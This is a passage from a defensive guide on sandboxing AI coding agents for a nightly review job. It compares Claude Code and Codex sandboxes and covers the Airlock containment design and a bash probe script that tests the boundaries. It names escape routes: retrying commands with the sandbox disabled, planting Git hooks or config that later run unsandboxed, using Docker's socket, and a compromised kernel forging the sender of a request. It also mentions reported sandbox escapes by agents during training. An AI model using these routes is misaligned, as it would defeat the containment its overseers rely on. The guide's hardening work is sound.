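Anthropic's sandbox runtime instead puts the whole Claude Code process inside Seatbelt or bubblewrap. This covers the file tools, MCP servers and hooks, but the limits have to be looser because the harness must reach the model and save its own files. The runtime therefore has to allow connections to `api.anthropic.com` and writes to `~/.claude`, both of which a sandbox around each command can forbid. Anthropic suggests combining the two kinds of boundary by running its command sandbox inside a container or virtual machine.

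### When the sandbox can't start

When a container blocks the sandbox, the harness can fail closed by refusing the command, or it can run the command without a sandbox. Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults favours refusal, because a set-up mistake then stops some work from being done instead of removing the protection.

Claude Code runs the command anyway unless the team sets `sandbox.failIfUnavailable`. It also has two settings that can weaken a sandbox that does start:

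- When the sandbox makes a command fail, the model can retry it with a parameter called `dangerouslyDisableSandbox`. The retry needs permission, so an unattended run in Manual mode should refuse it, but `bypassPermissions` mode would presumably allow it. Setting `allowUnsandboxedCommands` to `false` makes Claude Code ignore the parameter.
- `enableWeakerNestedSandbox` lets the sandbox start inside an unprivileged container. Anthropic says this considerably weakens security and should be used only where something else provides isolation.

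The evidence of a recent change to Codex is thin. *Codex CLI Permission Hardening*, an independent article, reports that version 0.150.0 made Codex fail closed on Linux and Windows, as it already did on macOS. The change it describes applies to paths whose permissions Codex can't evaluate, which Codex now blocks instead of allowing, and not to a sandbox that can't start.

The article's source is another independent guide, not OpenAI. The change is also missing from Tech Dev Notes' *Codex CLI 0.150.0* (2026), a third-party list of that version's changes. The article may well be right, but a team shouldn't depend on it.

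The evidence for an earlier decision is better. According to a commit message in a mirror at git.halfakop.ru, when OpenAI prepared to let users restrict reading, it changed the sandbox types that couldn't enforce this so that they would fail closed instead of silently granting wider access. This matters for the nightly job because its profile restricts reading.

If the team runs Codex with full access inside a container, Codex won't keep the project read-only, so the team would have to mount it read-only from outside. For the nightly job, it is better to use Codex's own sandbox inside the container. OpenAI publishes an example container that includes bubblewrap, which makes this possible if the container grants the necessary rights.

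### Why configuration and Git directories stay read-only

Codex keeps `.git`, `.codex` and `.agents` read-only, along with everything inside them, even when the rest of the project is writable. OpenAI's documentation doesn't say why, but Anthropic explains why Claude Code's configuration needs similar protection. A sandboxed session that can change it could add hooks, permission rules or MCP servers, which would run without a sandbox the next time someone starts Claude Code.

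The same reasoning applies to Codex. The `.codex` directory can hold rules that let commands run outside the sandbox. The `.git` directory can hold hooks, scripts that Git runs at events such as a commit. If an agent could add a hook, the next developer to commit would run the agent's script with full rights.

Let X be the set of files that some program outside the sandbox will later run or treat as configuration. The agent's writable set W should not overlap with it:

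W ∩ X = ∅

A strict read-only sandbox meets this condition because W is empty. A writable project rarely does, because X also includes build scripts and installed packages, such as the altered copy of Prettier in OpenAI's example. Codex's protected directories cover only the part of X that OpenAI can predict for every project.

In some projects, `.git` is a file that points to Git's data in another directory. Codex protects both the file and that directory, but it protects `.codex` and `.agents` only if they already exist as directories. OpenAI's description leaves it unclear whether a command could create `.codex` in a project without one. A team whose job has write access can create both directories before the run and test that commands can't write to them.

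Anthropic's runtime has a gap of this kind on Linux. It lists the protected paths once, at launch, so if the session clones another repository, the list doesn't cover the new repository's hooks. On macOS the runtime checks each write as it happens, so it covers those hooks too. Anthropic advises users to review the writable directories after an unattended run and, on Linux, anything the session created.

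### What containers and virtual machines share with the host

| Boundary | Kernel | Files | What would let a command out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating-system sandbox | The host's | The host's, with limits | A bug in the host's kernel |
| Container | The host's | Its own, plus any directories the team mounts | A bug in the host's kernel |
| Virtual machine | Its own | Its own, plus any folders the team shares | A bug in the hypervisor, the program that runs virtual machines |

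A container and an operating-system sandbox depend on the same kernel, so putting one inside the other adds little protection against a kernel bug. The container still helps with confidentiality, because the agent can't read a developer's home directory unless somebody mounts it. A virtual machine has its own kernel. Anthropic considers a dedicated virtual machine the strongest separation, but it also takes the most effort to set up.

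A team can undo any of these boundaries by giving commands access to the software that manages them. A sandboxed command that can use Docker's control socket effectively has access to the host, because Docker carries out the command's requests with Docker's own rights. Davidovich and colleagues closed a similar route in Boundary-Bench by blocking the agent from their sandbox provider's control ports.

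*Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) cites an October 2026 OpenAI report on several cases of agents escaping different sandboxes during training. These cases show that escape is possible, but not how likely it is for an agent that only looks for bugs in a calendar program.

### Airlock

Airlock is designed to contain an agent that has taken control of the entire virtual machine it runs in. The agent runs in one virtual machine, and a supervisor that holds the policies, credentials and logs runs in another. The processor and its firmware hide both machines' memory from the host's operating system. The agent's machine has no disk or network connection of its own, so it must send file and network requests to the supervisor's machine.

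The user writes one file policy, a list of paths with read or write access, and Airlock applies it at two layers:

1. Inside the agent's machine, a small program called the broker turns the policy into Landlock rules and starts the agent under them.
2. In the supervisor's machine, a policy engine checks file requests against the same rules before the storage service carries them out.

An agent that controls its own kernel can switch off the Landlock rules, but it still has to get past the policy engine. The engine can hold several sets of rules, L₁ to Lₖ, that apply to the sender of a request r. It allows the request only if all of them do:

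allow(r) = L₁(r) ∧ L₂(r) ∧ … ∧ Lₖ(r)

If no rules apply to the sender, the engine refuses the request. The user's policy can narrow Airlock's built-in rules but can't widen them.

The engine relies on the kernel of the agent's machine to identify which user sent a request, which may weaken the second layer. A kernel under the agent's control could label a request as the administrator's, and the engine might then apply the administrator's rules instead of the user's narrower policy. It is therefore safer to assume that a fully compromised machine could touch anything the administrator's rules allow. The engine also caches a file's permissions while the file is open. Saltzer and Schroeder distrusted this kind of shortcut, but it matters little if the policy stays the same during a run.

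Both layers also share any mistake in the policy. If the user forgets to exclude a file of passwords, neither layer will protect it. Let a and b be the chances that each layer fails on its own, and c the chance of a fault they share. Both fail with probability:

c + (1 − c) × a × b

If two layers each have a 1% chance of failing and share no fault, the chance that both fail is 0.01%. A shared fault with a 0.5% chance of occurring raises that to 0.51%. These numbers are invented, but they show why a second layer adds much less protection when it depends on the same policy or kernel as the first.

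No processor with the necessary Arm security features was on sale when Abdollahi and colleagues built the prototype, so they checked in an emulator that it worked and measured its speed on a development board without that hardware. Across 12 tasks, each run six times, the average time for local work rose from 15.5 to 20.7 seconds. Total time rose by 7%, from 85.7 to 91.4 seconds, because the agent spent most of it waiting for the model. Logging every connection to a tamper-proof record outside the machine added another 4%.

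File operations slowed by no more than 14%, except in a test that forced every small write to disk immediately, where throughput fell by 35%.

These overheads look acceptable, though they could change on real hardware. The security case is less well tested because it rests on reasoning about the design rather than attacks against the prototype. The policy engine is only 552 lines of code, which fits Anderson's requirement that people can verify it, but its protection also depends on the Linux kernel in the supervisor's machine.

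A team can get part of the benefit with ordinary tools. It can share the repository with a virtual machine as a read-only folder, run Codex's read-only sandbox inside that machine, and add one writable folder for the reports. A command that escaped the sandbox and took over the virtual machine's kernel would still have to get past the host's read-only share to change the repository.

### Testing the boundary before a run

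Davidovich and colleagues ran three kinds of probe before each Boundary-Bench run. Direct probes tried a forbidden action. Adversarial probes tried to get around the limits, for example through a nested shell or a raw network address. Enablement probes confirmed that permitted actions still worked. If a required probe failed, the researchers discarded the attempt and started again with a new sandbox.

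The nightly job can do the same with `codex sandbox`:

```bash
#!/bin/bash
export CODEX_HOME=/srv/nightly/codex-home
cd /srv/nightly/repo || exit 1

box() { codex sandbox linux --permissions-profile nightly-review "$@"; }
stop() { echo "$1"; exit 1; }
allowed() { box "$@" || stop "Should work: $*"; }
blocked() {
  "$@" || stop "Broken probe: $*"
  rm -f probe.txt
  ! box "$@" || stop "Should fail: $*"
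}

allowed ls
allowed touch /tmp/probe.txt
blocked touch probe.txt
blocked bash -c 'bash -c "touch probe.txt"'
blocked cat /srv/nightly/decoy.txt
blocked timeout 5 bash -c ': > /dev/tcp/1.1.1.1/443'
```

The last four lines test whether the sandbox blocks writing to the project, writing to it through a nested shell, reading a harmless decoy file outside the project, and opening a network connection. The `blocked` function first runs each command outside the sandbox, where it should succeed. Otherwise, a failure caused by a missing decoy file or a broken network cable would be mistaken for the sandbox blocking the command. The two `allowed` lines detect a sandbox that can't start, since every command would then fail and all four forbidden actions would appear blocked.

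The scheduled script should run these probes every night and start the agent only if they pass, because an update to the kernel, the container or Codex could change the result. The probes don't cover MCP servers or hooks. They also select the profile by name, so the team still needs the trial run in which the agent itself tries to read the decoy.

Claude Code users need a similar test if they use the sandbox runtime. If its default settings file is missing, the runtime still starts with strict built-in limits, and Anthropic warns that starting without errors doesn't prove the settings loaded. A team can check by trying to write to a path that only its own settings make writable.

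Probes like these find mistakes in the set-up, but they won't find a kernel bug that nobody knows about. The team can limit that risk by installing security updates promptly and keeping anything valuable off the machine.
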